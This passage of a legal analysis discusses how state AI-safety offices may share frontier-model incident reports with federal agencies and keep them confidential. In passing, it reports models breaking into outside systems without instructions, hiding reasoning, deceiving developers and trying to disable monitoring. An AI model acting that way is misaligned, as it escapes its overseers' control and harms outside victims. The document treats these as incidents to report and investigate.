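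An official who wants more certainty can send the report to another New York agency and ask that agency to involve federal agencies under its own powers. The state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services is an obvious candidate because it is a governmental entity on any reading of the clause. The original act would have required developers to submit audit reports to the division, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

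### The two states' clauses compared

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Who may send | Cal OES or the Attorney General | The New York office |
| Recipients named | The Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies | "Other governmental entities", with the Attorney General named separately |
| Documents covered | Incident reports and covered employee reports | Incident reports and internal-use summaries |
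| Factors for the decision | None beyond the four risks | Five, in an open-ended list |
| Risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security | The sender "shall strongly consider" them | The office "may consider" them |
| Role of the Attorney General under the clause | May send reports | The office must consider sending reports and summaries to the Attorney General |

If a developer reports the same incident in both states, Cal OES will have the clearer authority to send its copy to the FBI, but the New York office will probably receive its copy first. The doubt about New York's authority is too small to justify waiting for California's copy. The natural reading of New York's clause also lets the office send its report to Cal OES, but California's clause does not let Cal OES send reports to New York.

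### How DFS could settle the procedure

Section 1429 lets the office adopt rules to implement the act "as needed". It also lets the office consider "additional reporting or publication requirements", such as "post-critical safety incident information, sharing plans and protocols". That phrase seems to let the office write a protocol for sharing reports with other agencies, though it may have a different meaning.

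The examples all illustrate requirements to report or publish information, which would ordinarily apply to developers. "Sharing plans and protocols" could therefore mean that a developer must share its safety plans with the office, or that it must have a plan for sharing information after an incident. The comma before "sharing" may be a mistake, which would favor the second reading. Neither reading clearly concerns how the office sends a report to the FBI.

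The office does not need the phrase for that purpose. Its general power to implement the act covers the sharing clause, and a rule about transfers should rely on that power. The examples are more useful for improving what the office receives. A rule could require the details that the four standard items omit and make them part of the incident report. The office could then send them under the sharing clause without having to argue that they count as a report.

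A rule on transfers could settle several other matters:

- that "governmental entities" includes federal agencies
- which officials may approve a transfer, and how quickly they must decide when an intrusion is continuing
- whether the office must consider the four risks that the act makes optional
- when the office will tell the developer, and when it will send a report without notice

DFS cannot broaden the act by rule, and a court would decide for itself what "governmental entities" means. A rule would still put DFS's interpretation on record before a dispute arose, and developers could object during the comment period instead of suing in the middle of an emergency.

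DFS does not appear to have proposed a rule under section 1429 by the end of November 2026. New York's State Administrative Procedure Act generally requires an agency to publish a proposed rule and take comments for at least 60 days, so a rule proposed in December could not take effect through the ordinary process before February 2027. An emergency rule can apply immediately, but only for 90 days unless the agency renews it. The office can adopt instructions for its own staff without making a rule. A protocol that named the approving officials and included a form for recording the factors would be enough to begin with.

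The office's preparations so far concern what developers must file. DFS has named it the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT. It opened a registration portal for large developers on 10 November, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), and they must register by 1 January. DFS's guidance makes internal-use summaries due 30 days after each calendar quarter ends, the National Law Review reports. Summaries for the first quarter of 2027 will therefore be due by 30 April unless a developer agrees another schedule with the office. The office should soon hold documents of interest to a federal agency, even if no incident occurs.

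New York has also created two likely recipients for the reports. On 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The governor launched a research center at Binghamton University that will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review developers' safety frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Binghamton is part of the state university system, so the center is probably a governmental entity, and the office could ask the center's researchers to explain a technical report before deciding which federal agency needs it.

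Lawmakers may change the act before the office has much experience with it. A proposed second version would give regulators more authority to scrutinize how companies develop models and would require independent audits, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). The current sharing clause does not mention audit reports. If the office would receive them under the new version, the bill should specify whether it may share them, and naming federal agencies as recipients would take only a few more words.

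### Illinois

Illinois followed California's wording. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, the Springfield Business Journal reported. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that it takes effect on the same day as New York's act. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to both the state's Attorney General and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. They have 72 hours from learning facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred.

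Either recipient may send an incident report to the General Assembly, the Governor, "the federal government" or appropriate state agencies. Both must strongly consider the same four risks as Cal OES. The Illinois Attorney General is in a better position than California's to act alone, because developers must send that office its own copy of every incident report.

Illinois's power to share is narrower than California's or New York's. Section 15(e) covers only incident reports. It omits internal-use summaries, as California's clause does, and also covered employee reports, which California's clause includes. The act still protects Illinois employees who report directly to a federal authority. Section 15(e) also does not cover auditors' reports from the annual audits that large developers must commission from 2028.

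The Illinois act uses both disputed phrases: "the federal government" in its sharing clause, and "other governmental entities" for the inquiries that a developer's contact must handle. A developer in New York could cite this as proof that drafters distinguish between the two. But Illinois passed its act after New York had settled its own text, so it is poor evidence of what New York's legislature meant. The contact provision would also make as little sense in Illinois as in New York if "other governmental entities" excluded the FBI.

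California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident the same way, so from January a single event could lead to reports in all three states. If a developer disputed New York's power to send its copy to a federal agency, officials in California or Illinois could send theirs under express authority. But neither California's nor Illinois's sharing clause covers internal-use summaries, so a federal agency that wants one from a state office will depend much more on New York's two undefined words.

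## Choosing which federal agency should receive a report

A state official with an incident report will usually choose between the FBI and CISA. The report should go first to the FBI if a person may have committed a crime, and to CISA if a model seems to have acted on its own and outside systems are at risk. Sector regulators and the two federal AI centers are mostly useful as second recipients.

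None of these agencies needs a special law to accept a report that a state volunteers, and the state's sharing clause authorizes the state to send it. Acting on the report does require legal authority, and some agencies have much more of it than others.

### The FBI

Under 28 U.S.C. § 533, the Attorney General may appoint officials to detect and prosecute federal crimes, and Justice Department regulations give most of the investigative work to the FBI. The FBI can act on a report that contains little detail. Under guidelines the Attorney General issued in 2008, agents with a proper purpose may open an "assessment" without any evidence of a crime, and may then interview people and search government records. They may open a preliminary investigation if they have information suggesting a possible crime. They need specific facts to open a full investigation, in which they can seek search warrants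 and wiretaps. The four items in a state report would often support a preliminary investigation.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers break-ins, whether the intruder targets a developer or uses a model to attack someone else. Model weights are very likely trade secrets, as long as the developer keeps them confidential. Under the Economic Espionage Act, stealing a trade secret for someone's commercial benefit carries up to 10 years in prison, or up to 15 if the thief means to benefit a foreign government. In 2024, prosecutors charged a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, under the same act with stealing confidential files about the company's AI data centers.

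Separate statutes ban biological and chemical weapons. They cover attempts and conspiracies as well as finished weapons, so the FBI can arrest someone who has begun making a pathogen from a model's instructions, even if no one has fallen ill. A state would probably learn of such a case from an employee or from a developer that reports before it has to.

The FBI cannot repair a victim's network or order a developer to pause a model on safety grounds. The FBI may also be slow to warn other potential victims, since a public warning can alert a suspect to the investigation. The state will probably hear little after it sends the report, because federal rules keep grand jury matters secret and agents rarely discuss open cases.

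### When no human committed the act

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes a person or company that intentionally accesses a computer without authorization. A model is neither, so prosecutors cannot charge it, and they may be unable to charge anyone else. If OpenAI's staff meant their models to attack only a test environment in July, none of them intentionally accessed Hugging Face's servers. Carelessness would not be enough, because the act punishes reckless damage only when the access itself was intentional.

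Companies can be criminally liable for what their employees do at work, but prosecutors would generally still need to show that an employee had the required intent. They would have a stronger case against someone who learned that a model was inside another company's systems and let it continue. A few federal offenses require only negligence. The Clean Water Act, for example, punishes negligent pollution, so a company whose model opened the wrong valve at a chemical plant could face charges.

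The FBI can still investigate at the start, because an intrusion by a model acting on its own looks much like an intrusion by a person using one. Agents can seek a warrant before identifying an offender. They can no longer do so if the evidence shows that nobody committed a crime, which could happen while the model is still causing harm.

In 2021, a federal court let the FBI remove hackers' malicious code from hundreds of privately owned Microsoft Exchange servers. The warrant depended on the code's connection to a crime. If a model copied itself onto other people's computers and no human had committed a crime, prosecutors would struggle to get a similar warrant to delete the copies. CISA could warn the owners, but they would have to delete the copies themselves.

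### CISA

Section 659 of Title 6 makes CISA a hub for exchanging information about cyber risks and incidents with organizations outside the federal government, including states. CISA may also give them technical help if they ask. It can therefore take a report from Cal OES, work out which software flaw a model used, and alert the companies that run the same software.

CISA is well placed to connect seemingly separate incidents. In November 2026 it revised its reporting form to help analysts spot attacks that belong to the same campaign, according to Help Net Security's *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked* (2026). The form uses terms from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' techniques, so that victims describe the same behavior in the same words. A developer's report could add connections that no victim can see. In July, for instance, OpenAI's records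 could link its models' intrusions into different online services, when each service could see only the intrusion into its own systems.

CISA's powers over private companies are weak. It can order federal civilian agencies to fix a flaw, but it can only advise a developer or a victim. It cannot search a developer's offices, fine the company or make it shut down a model. It can subpoena an internet provider to learn who operates a vulnerable device related to critical infrastructure, but only so that it can warn them. A developer can generally decline to discuss its training methods with CISA.

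CISA is also less useful for incidents that don't affect a computer network. Its staff could do little with a report that a model hid its reasoning from its developer but stayed inside the test environment.

### The 2022 incident reporting act

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will require many companies to report serious cyber incidents to CISA once CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA missed the rule's statutory deadline of October 2025 (Infosecurity Magazine, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*) and then its own target of September 2026. It sent the rule to the White House for review on 1 October. On 11 November the rule was still pending, and its final terms and start date were unknown (MeriTalk, *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form*, 2026).

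For now, most private companies report to CISA only if they choose to, but some industry rules require it. Operators of the high-voltage grid, for instance, must already notify CISA of certain cyber incidents under reliability standards. Infosecurity Magazine overlooks such rules when it says that only federal civilian agencies must report.

The rule that CISA proposed in April 2024 would give a company 72 hours to report a substantial cyber incident after it reasonably believes one has occurred, and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. It would cover companies in 16 critical infrastructure sectors if they exceed the size limit for a small business, plus some smaller ones. Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026) cites CISA's estimate that about 316,000 entities would be covered. Information technology is one of the sectors, so the leading AI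 developers would very probably have to report unless the final rule is narrower.

CIRCIA could cover incidents that the state laws miss. For example, a developer might have to tell CISA about a theft of model weights that hurts nobody, because the proposed rule covers a substantial loss of confidentiality. But a model that deceives its developer during internal use may not jeopardize any information system in the sense CIRCIA requires, so a state could also hold a report that CISA would never receive from the company.

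A report that a state forwards would not satisfy the developer's own duty under CIRCIA, which falls on the company that experienced the incident. The company may have a third party, such as a law firm, file for it, but a state office that forwards a report on its own initiative is not filing on the company's behalf. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) describes an exception for companies that have already reported to another federal agency with which CISA has an information-sharing agreement. Cal OES and DFS are not federal agencies, so a developer that relied on one of them to inform CISA could still be in breach.

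A report that a state forwards to CISA could count as a voluntary report under CIRCIA. Section 681c of Title 6 lets "entities" report cyber incidents that they have no duty to report, and it does not limit them to incidents they suffered themselves. The term is therefore better read to include a state office, though CISA could decide otherwise in its final rule. The classification matters mainly for CIRCIA's confidentiality protections.

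A state's report could also lead CISA to question the developer. Once the rule is in force, CISA may ask a covered company for information if it has reason to believe that the company failed to report an incident. It can base that belief on information the government already has, which would include a report from Cal OES. If the company does not answer adequately within 72 hours, CISA may issue a subpoena and ask the Attorney General to enforce it in court. CISA could use this power only for an incident that the company should have reported. Developers' lawyers will know this, and many will file with CISA at the same time as with the state.

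### Sector regulators

A federal sector regulator can usually act against the firm harmed by an incident, but not against the developer of the model that caused the harm. So it would mainly use a state report to tell the firms it supervises what to look for.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation divide federal supervision of banks. They can examine a bank's systems and order it to correct unsafe practices. A bank must already notify its regulator of a serious computer incident within 36 hours of determining that one has occurred, so the regulator will often know about the harm before a state report arrives, but it may not know that an AI model caused it.

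Bank regulators have one possible source of authority over a developer, the Bank Service Company Act, which lets them examine certain services that an outside company performs for a bank. If a developer's model processed a bank's transactions under contract, examiners might be able to inspect that service, but they could not use the act to inspect the developer's unrelated training runs.

The Treasury Department may be a better recipient for a report of an incident that affects many banks. Its Office of Cybersecurity and Critical Infrastructure Protection shares threat information with the financial sector and coordinates responses to incidents, according to Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*. In New York, DFS supervises state-chartered banks and insurers, so it can also question them itself without waiting for a federal agency.

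For electricity, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission is a poor first contact in an emergency because it mainly approves reliability standards for the high-voltage grid and penalizes companies that break them. The Department of Energy can do more, because the Secretary of Energy can order grid operators to take protective measures if the President declares a grid security emergency under section 215A of the Federal Power Act. For a cyber incident, the section refers to a "malicious act", and a lawyer could reasonably question whether a model can commit one without human direction. Neither agency can use these powers against an AI developer unless the developer owns or operates part of the grid, such as a large power plant.

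In health care, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) enforces security rules for patient data against hospitals, insurers and the contractors that handle data for them. A developer that processes a hospital's patient records can be one of those contractors, in which case HHS can investigate how it protected the records. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which is part of HHS, regulates medical devices and can order recalls. The FDA is the best agency to receive a report that a model built into a device has injured patients. It can do little about misuse of a general-purpose chatbot that the developer never marketed for medical use.

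The Federal Trade Commission, which is not a sector regulator, is an exception to this pattern. It can investigate most companies for unfair or deceptive practices, including an AI developer that misled customers about its safeguards. But its investigations often take months or years, so it is a suitable recipient for evidence of misconduct but not for emergency reports.

A regulator also sees only its own industry. In November 2026, technical failures affected Microsoft, United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase and several federal agencies within days of each other. The Los Angeles Times reported that administration officials told Congress the outages had separate causes, and that lawmakers from both parties were skeptical. A bank regulator could not have tested that explanation by itself. If a state report suggests that one model is affecting several industries, CISA should receive it before any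 of those industries' regulators.

### The two federal AI centers

Three federal agencies have invited developers to share incident information with two specialist centers. The invitation appears in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published on 16 October. The document uses "super intelligence", or SI, to mean AI. A recent executive order told federal agencies to use that term in most official documents, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains.

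The document contains ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test advanced AI agents, covering incident preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. According to a summary in the National Law Review, a developer that follows them will preserve the model's weights, its network logs and a time-stamped record of what each agent did. A federal agency would want these records after reading a four-item state report.

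The practices apply to many more events than the state laws do. An "SI control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise its operator's rules or safeguards. Nobody has to be hurt, and the practices also cover near misses. The July hack would very probably qualify, even though Cal OES put it below California's threshold. The definition excludes actions caused by an attacker's hidden instructions or a planted backdoor. An event excluded for either reason probably involves a human offender and belongs with the FBI.

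The National Law Review advises developers to first meet their legal duties to report to CISA and law enforcement, then voluntarily share AI-specific information with NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center (SISC). These voluntary reports should focus on what the AI agent did without permission and why, since a list of compromised systems would not explain its behavior.

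The practices are addressed to companies, not state offices. The document's introduction, stated audience and definitions do not mention reports from states, and neither do the accounts of the reporting practices in the National Law Review and The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Summaries can omit details, so an official should check the wording of the ninth practice before citing it to a developer. In any case, a voluntary federal document cannot expand or reduce a state's power to share. Both centers are federal bodies, so a state office may send them an incident report on the same basis as it may send one to the FBI.

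CAISSI has tested frontier models and their safeguards, so its staff may be able to explain why a model behaved as it did, but they cannot make a developer hand over or change a model. SISC belongs to an agency that gathers foreign intelligence, so it is useful if a foreign government may have stolen model weights or directed an attack. The NSA (2026) described the practices as particularly important for people defending national security systems and defense contractors. SISC does not investigate crimes, and a developer may be more wary of an intelligence agency than of a standards body.

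The centers' roles may change. NIST's 2 November 2026 bulletin, *Workshop on SI Incident Management*, lists information sharing and a clearer division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as areas for future work. State offices should ask NIST to include them in that work, since they will hold reports that the federal centers may want.

### One recipient or several

Neither state's sharing clause limits how many federal agencies may receive a report. Sending it to several at once can save time, especially in California, where the report may already be 15 days old. It also reduces the chance that the report reaches only agencies that cannot act on it or do not read it.

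Each additional agency that receives a report increases the risk of a leak and adds another set of disclosure rules the state must understand. Cal OES would find it harder to show that it had weighed the developer's cybersecurity if it sent details of an unrepaired software flaw to six agencies when two could handle it. The agencies' aims can also conflict. For example, CISA may want to publish a warning while the FBI wants to watch an intruder unnoticed.

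A report sent to only one federal agency may not stay there. PPD-41, a 2016 presidential directive, requires the first federal agency that learns of a cyber incident to notify other relevant agencies rapidly. Once CIRCIA's rule takes effect, a federal agency that receives an entity's report of a cyber incident will have to give it to CISA within 24 hours. Whether that applies to a report from a state office is debatable, but the state should plan as if it does. A state that wants to limit circulation should therefore send less information, because it can't rely on the agency it chooses to keep the report confidential.

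The state should generally send the full report to one agency and add a second only if that agency has a different job to do at the same time. For example, the FBI can look for a thief while CISA helps the victim. The second agency will often need only part of the report. A bank regulator should know which flaw the model exploited, but it does not need to know how the developer monitors its models. The state should tell each recipient who else has the report so the agencies can agree on when to issue a warning.

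The official should usually call the developer first and ask which agencies know about the incident, because one of them, such as the FBI, may already have a fuller account. The official should not call if someone at the developer may be responsible, because the question could lead that person to destroy evidence.

### Matching the incident to the recipient

NIST has proposed dividing AI incidents into attacks on AI systems and harm caused by their misuse or malfunction. This is a useful starting point, but a state official also needs to ask whether a person was responsible, because the FBI's powers depend on that. If nobody knows yet, the report should go to the FBI first, because evidence may be permanently lost in the first days and the FBI can hand the matter to another agency if it finds no crime.

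The table assumes that the state's sharing clause covers the document and that the developer has not already given the agency the same information.

| Type of incident | First recipient | Second recipient | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person steals or alters model weights | FBI | SISC if a foreign government may be involved; otherwise CISA | Agents may need warrants quickly, and the second agency can help trace the intrusion or contain it |
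| A person uses a model to make a weapon | FBI | HHS for a biological or chemical weapon; the Department of Energy for a nuclear or radiological one | The FBI can arrest suspects, while the second agency has expertise in the material |
| A person uses a model to attack computers | FBI | CISA | The FBI can pursue the attacker while CISA helps victims |
| A model breaks into outside systems, apparently without instructions | CISA | FBI, until investigators rule out a human offender | Other potential victims need a warning, and there may be nobody to prosecute |
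| A model acting without instructions disrupts a bank or power company | CISA | The bank's federal regulator or the Department of Energy | CISA can warn other industries, while the second agency can direct the affected firms |
| A model in a medical device injures patients | FDA | CAISSI | The FDA can order a recall, and CAISSI may be able to explain the model's behavior |
| A model deceives its developer without affecting outside systems | CAISSI | None at first | There is probably no crime or outside victim, and the main need is technical analysis |
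| The cause is unknown and harm is continuing | FBI | CISA | Evidence may disappear, and victims may need help before anyone identifies the cause |

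## Keeping a report confidential under state law after it is sent

A state agency that gives one outsider a document exempt from public disclosure may lose the right to withhold it from everyone else. Cal OES very probably keeps that right when it sends an incident report to a federal agency, and a three-sentence commitment from the recipient removes most of the doubt. New York's act keeps a report exempt after the office shares it, but a wrong section number makes it less clear that internal-use summaries are protected.

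### California's waiver rule

The California Public Records Act lets any person request a state agency's records. Carolan's *Open Government Guide* (2023) explains that "person" includes companies, even foreign ones, so a rival developer could request an incident report just as a newspaper could. SB 53's exemption lets Cal OES refuse both requests.

Cal OES could lose that exemption. Under *Government Code section 7921.505*, as published by Public.Law, a state agency that discloses an exempt record "to a member of the public" waives the exemption and must then give the record to anyone who asks.

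The rule comes from *Black Panther Party v. Kehoe* (1974). The Black Panther Party had asked a state licensing bureau for consumers' complaints about collection agencies. The bureau refused, although it routinely gave copies to the agencies concerned. The appeals court accepted that the complaints were exempt from disclosure but held that giving copies to the collection agencies destroyed the exemption. Friedman wrote in the court's opinion that records under the act are "completely public or completely confidential", and that officials may not pick who sees them. The Legislature put that principle into the statute in 1981.

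Covered employee reports are the most exposed to this rule. If the Attorney General gave a developer a copy of an employee's report and asked for a response, the facts would closely match *Kehoe*, and a newspaper could ask for the report too. An exception covers disclosures in legal proceedings, but an informal inquiry may not qualify. Asking the developer questions without handing over the report would be safer. Friedman pointed out that the bureau could have told a collection agency the nature of a complaint without giving it a copy.

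The waiver rule probably applies to these reports. It applies "notwithstanding any other law", and it covers the Public Records Act's own exemptions and "other similar provisions of law", which would ordinarily include SB 53's exemption. Cal OES could argue that the rule does not apply because SB 53 exempts the reports from the whole act, which contains the rule, but this argument is weak given the rule's wording.

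### Why federal officials are probably not "members of the public"

The Public Records Act's definition of a member of the public excludes officers, employees and agents of "a federal, state, or local agency" while they are doing their jobs, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Government Code* (2025). Sending an incident report to an FBI agent at work therefore does not waive any exemption from disclosure. The agent would count as a member of the public if a Cal OES official shared the report with them as a friend.

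In *Pasadena Police Officers Association v. Superior Court* (2015), an appeals court found that a city had not waived confidentiality by showing police officers a confidential report about a shooting in which they were involved. According to a passage quoted by the legal research site Alexi, waiver occurs "only if the agency discloses a document to a member of the public". The case supports the argument but does not settle it, because it did not involve a federal agency and the officers had their own right to see the report.

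The best objection is that one of the waiver rule's exceptions protects a disclosure to "a governmental agency that agrees to treat the disclosed material as confidential". A newspaper's lawyer would argue that the Legislature wouldn't have needed this exception if officials were never members of the public. Courts try to read a statute so that every part has an effect. California's constitution also requires courts to read limits on public access narrowly, and the agency has to prove that an exemption applies.

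Cal OES would very probably win. The exception would still have an effect, because "governmental agency" could include a tribal or foreign government, and the definition of a member of the public mentions neither. The definition also expressly names federal agencies, so a court would have to ignore the word "federal" to reach the opposite result.

Confidentiality is less certain when the recipient is a federal contractor or a congressional committee. Contractors do much of the federal government's cybersecurity work, and a contractor's analyst is not an employee of CISA, though the analyst may be its "agent". People do not ordinarily call Congress an agency, so a committee may fall outside both the definition and the exception. Cal OES should therefore be more cautious about sending a report to a committee.

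### A three-sentence undertaking

The exception for a governmental agency has three conditions. The agency must agree to treat the material as confidential. Only people whom "the person in charge of the agency" has authorized in writing may obtain it. The agency may use the information only for purposes consistent with existing law. An undertaking that met all three could read:

> CISA agrees to treat the attached report as confidential. Only people whom the Director of CISA has authorized in writing will have access to it. CISA will use the information only for purposes consistent with existing law.

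The agency could agree by email. The exception requires written authorization for the people who will see the material, but the agreement itself doesn't have to be in writing. However, if a newspaper sued years later, Cal OES would have to prove that the agency had agreed, and an email is much better evidence than an official's memory of a telephone call.

The second condition is the hardest to meet quickly. The person in charge of the FBI is most naturally its Director, not the head of the Sacramento field office, and the Director's signature would be hard to get at short notice. A standing authorization that covers a named team should be enough, since the exception does not require a new one for each document. Cal OES could ask the FBI and CISA for one before it has a report to send.

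Federal lawyers will probably want to add "to the extent federal law allows" to the agency's promise of confidentiality. Cal OES should accept that wording, because a federal agency cannot promise to disobey a federal records law. If the exception required an unqualified promise, it would never protect a disclosure to a federal agency.

If people are in danger and the recipient has not replied, Cal OES should send the report anyway and rely on the definition. SB 53's sharing clause does not require the undertaking, which protects against an argument that would probably fail.

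Another exception protects disclosures under a statute that "limits disclosure of specified writings to certain purposes". SB 53's sharing clause limits who may receive a report but not what they may use it for, so the exception is a poor substitute for the undertaking.

The undertaking should also cover copies. The waiver rule applies when a state or local agency discloses a record, so the exemption should still apply if CISA shows the report to a company without being asked. It might not apply if Cal OES asked CISA to give the company a copy, because a court could treat CISA as simply delivering the report for Cal OES. When Cal OES wants a federal agency to warn a victim, it should ask the agency to write the warning in its own words.

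### Reports sent to the wrong person

The leading case on accidental disclosure is the Supreme Court of California's *Ardon v. City of Los Angeles* (2016). A taxpayer was suing Los Angeles over a tax, and a judge had ruled that some of the city's documents were privileged. Nearly five years later, the taxpayer's lawyer asked a different city office for records about the tax and received about 53 documents, including some of the privileged ones. The city asked for those back, but she refused, arguing that it had waived its privilege.

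All seven justices sided with the city, holding that only a "voluntary and knowing disclosure" waives an exemption. They reasoned that the waiver rule exists to stop agencies from favoring one member of the public over another, and that an agency that releases a record by mistake is not favoring anyone.

The justices also warned agencies not to call a deliberate release a mistake. A judge will look at what the agency intended, what precautions it took and how quickly it tried to get the document back. Suppose an analyst at Cal OES means to email a report to an FBI agent, but the software fills in the address of a reporter with a similar name. Cal OES should ask the reporter that same day to delete it, and keep a record of having asked. It could then refuse other people's requests for the report.

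A state may still have the right to withhold a report after its contents become public, but that right does little for a developer whose training method has appeared in a newspaper. The lawyer in *Ardon* had a professional duty to stop reading privileged material that had obviously reached her by accident, but a reporter has no such duty, and American courts very rarely stop a newspaper from publishing. The Supreme Court of California cited an earlier decision that distinguished trade secrets from privileged documents on this point.

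The First Amendment Coalition's *Trade secrets in public records* advises that an agency can probably still claim an exemption until it discloses the records. So if Cal OES announces that it will release a report, or an official mistakenly promises one to a reporter, the agency can probably still withhold it.

### New York's wrong section number

New York's Freedom of Information Law also presumes that records are open, but the RAISE Act makes two exceptions. Section 1422(6) exempts incident reports that people submit to the office, and section 1422(5) exempts "any report transmitted from the office to another governmental entity". An official who sends an incident report to the FBI can therefore keep refusing public requests for it. The office doesn't need an undertaking to do this, but it would still be wise to ask for one as evidence that it shared the report in confidence.

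The exemption for internal-use summaries is less secure. Section 1422(6) also exempts a report of internal-use risk assessments "pursuant to section fourteen hundred twenty-one", but developers file their summaries under section 1422, not section 1421. The mistake was in the January 2026 bill and remains in the law (New York State Senate, *Section 1422*, 2026).

New York's drafters almost certainly introduced the mistake when they copied California's law. SB 53 puts the duty to send summaries in section 22757.12, among its transparency requirements, and its public-records exemption correctly cites that section. New York's equivalent is section 1421, but the drafters moved the duty to section 1422 and seem to have forgotten to update the cross-reference.

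A journalist who wanted a summary would argue that the exemption should be read literally. New York courts require an agency to show that a record falls squarely within an exemption, and a document that a developer files under section 1422 is not, on its face, a report "pursuant to" section 1421. Judges are often reluctant to correct a legislature's drafting, especially when doing so would close records to the public.

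But section 1421 mostly requires developers to publish information, and it does not require them to send the office any report of internal-use assessments. Read literally, this part of the exemption would protect either nothing or documents already on a company's website, and a court would hesitate to conclude that the legislature meant that.

The office can also defend the confidentiality of the summaries without correcting the statute. Section 1421(1)(j) requires a large developer's safety framework to describe how it assesses catastrophic risk from internal use. The assessments are therefore made "pursuant to" section 1421, and a summary of them is a report of those assessments. This reading is a little strained, but it gives every word some effect.

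The records law also exempts any document that a state statute specifically exempts. In *Capital Newspapers v. Burns* (1986), New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, said that the statute need not mention the records law if the legislature clearly intended confidentiality. The RAISE Act requires the office to let developers submit summaries "confidentially" and to limit who may see them, which is strong evidence of that intent. There is perhaps a four-in-five chance that a court would protect a whole summary on one of these grounds.

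A summary sent to a federal agency is less clearly protected than a report. The sharing clause refers separately to "reports" and "summaries", but its exemption after transfer covers only a "report", so a journalist could argue that the legislature left summaries out. The better view is that the drafters used "report" loosely, since the same section requires the office to protect "reports related to internal use", which must include the summaries.

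### Whether the trade-secret exemption fills the gap

If those arguments failed, the office would have to rely on the general exemptions in section 87(2) of the Public Officers Law. Paragraph (d) covers trade secrets and other information from a commercial enterprise whose disclosure would cause "substantial injury" to its competitive position. In *Encore College Bookstores v. Auxiliary Service Corporation* (1995), the Court of Appeals held that a business can meet this standard without proving actual harm, by showing that a competitor would find the information valuable and would otherwise have to spend money to get it.

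Paragraph (d) would protect much of what a rival would want from a summary, such as the capabilities of an unreleased model or the methods a developer uses to monitor it. It would not protect a sentence like "the model twice tried to disable its monitoring", which might embarrass the company and frighten its customers but would be of little use to a competitor. The office would have to release that sentence and black out the rest, unless another exemption applied. Paragraph (i), which protects the security of information technology systems, might apply if the sentence would help someone attack the developer's systems.

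The trade-secret exemption therefore fills only part of the gap. It also adds work, because the office would have to justify each deletion. A developer can help by asking for trade-secret treatment when it submits a document, as section 89(5) of the same law allows. The agency must then notify the developer before releasing the material and give it a chance to object.

DFS cannot fix the mistake by rule, since only a statute can create this kind of exemption. The legislature could fix it by changing "fourteen hundred twenty-one" to "fourteen hundred twenty-two" and adding "or summary" to the sharing clause. The proposed second version of the RAISE Act would be a convenient place to make both changes. Until then, developers have a reason to write their summaries cautiously.

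### Cover notes and emails

The exemptions protect reports, but an official who sends a report will usually write something to accompany it. A cover note might explain why the office thinks a foreign government was involved, and that explanation could be more sensitive than anything the developer wrote.

New York agencies can normally withhold many of their internal discussions under an exemption for "inter-agency" and "intra-agency" materials, but the exemption does not cover correspondence with a federal agency. In *Town of Waterford v New York State Dept. of Envtl. Conservation*, the town had asked the state's environmental department for records about the dredging of the Hudson River. The department withheld some that it had exchanged with the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). A lower court allowed this because of the agencies' "long-term collaborative relationship", according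 to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. The Court of Appeals disagreed, in an opinion by Lippman (2012), because the records law defines "agency" to mean state and local bodies, which excludes the EPA.

The court rejected one exemption but did not decide that sharing a record with a federal agency removes every other protection. The RAISE Act now gives incident reports their own protection. A summary on the blog Public Personnel Law (2012) makes the decision sound broader than it was by describing records that a state exchanges with a federal agency as not entitled to an exemption.

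Officials in New York should still assume that a journalist may obtain their emails to the FBI. Other exemptions could apply, including one for records whose release would interfere with a law enforcement investigation, but the office would have to prove that one applied. It is safer to keep the cover note to a sentence or two and discuss the rest by telephone.

California officials should be equally brief. SB 53 exempts a report that someone submits to Cal OES, but the exemption may not cover Cal OES's own analysis of that report. Cal OES could invoke the Public Records Act's catch-all exemption, but it would have to show that the public interest in secrecy "clearly outweighs" the public interest in disclosure.

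### What neither state can promise

Neither state can control how a federal agency responds to a federal records request. The California Attorney General's Office explains that the state's Public Records Act covers state and local agencies, while the federal Freedom of Information Act covers federal agencies. An official should therefore never tell a developer that an exemption in SB 53 or the RAISE Act will keep its report confidential once a federal agency has it.

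If a federal agency released its copy, the state's exemption would still formally apply, since the state itself had not disclosed anything to the public, but there would be little point in using it.

### Suing a state office that leaks a trade secret

A developer that loses a trade secret through a state official's carelessness can sue but may have trouble recovering its losses. This matters most for internal-use summaries and long amended reports.

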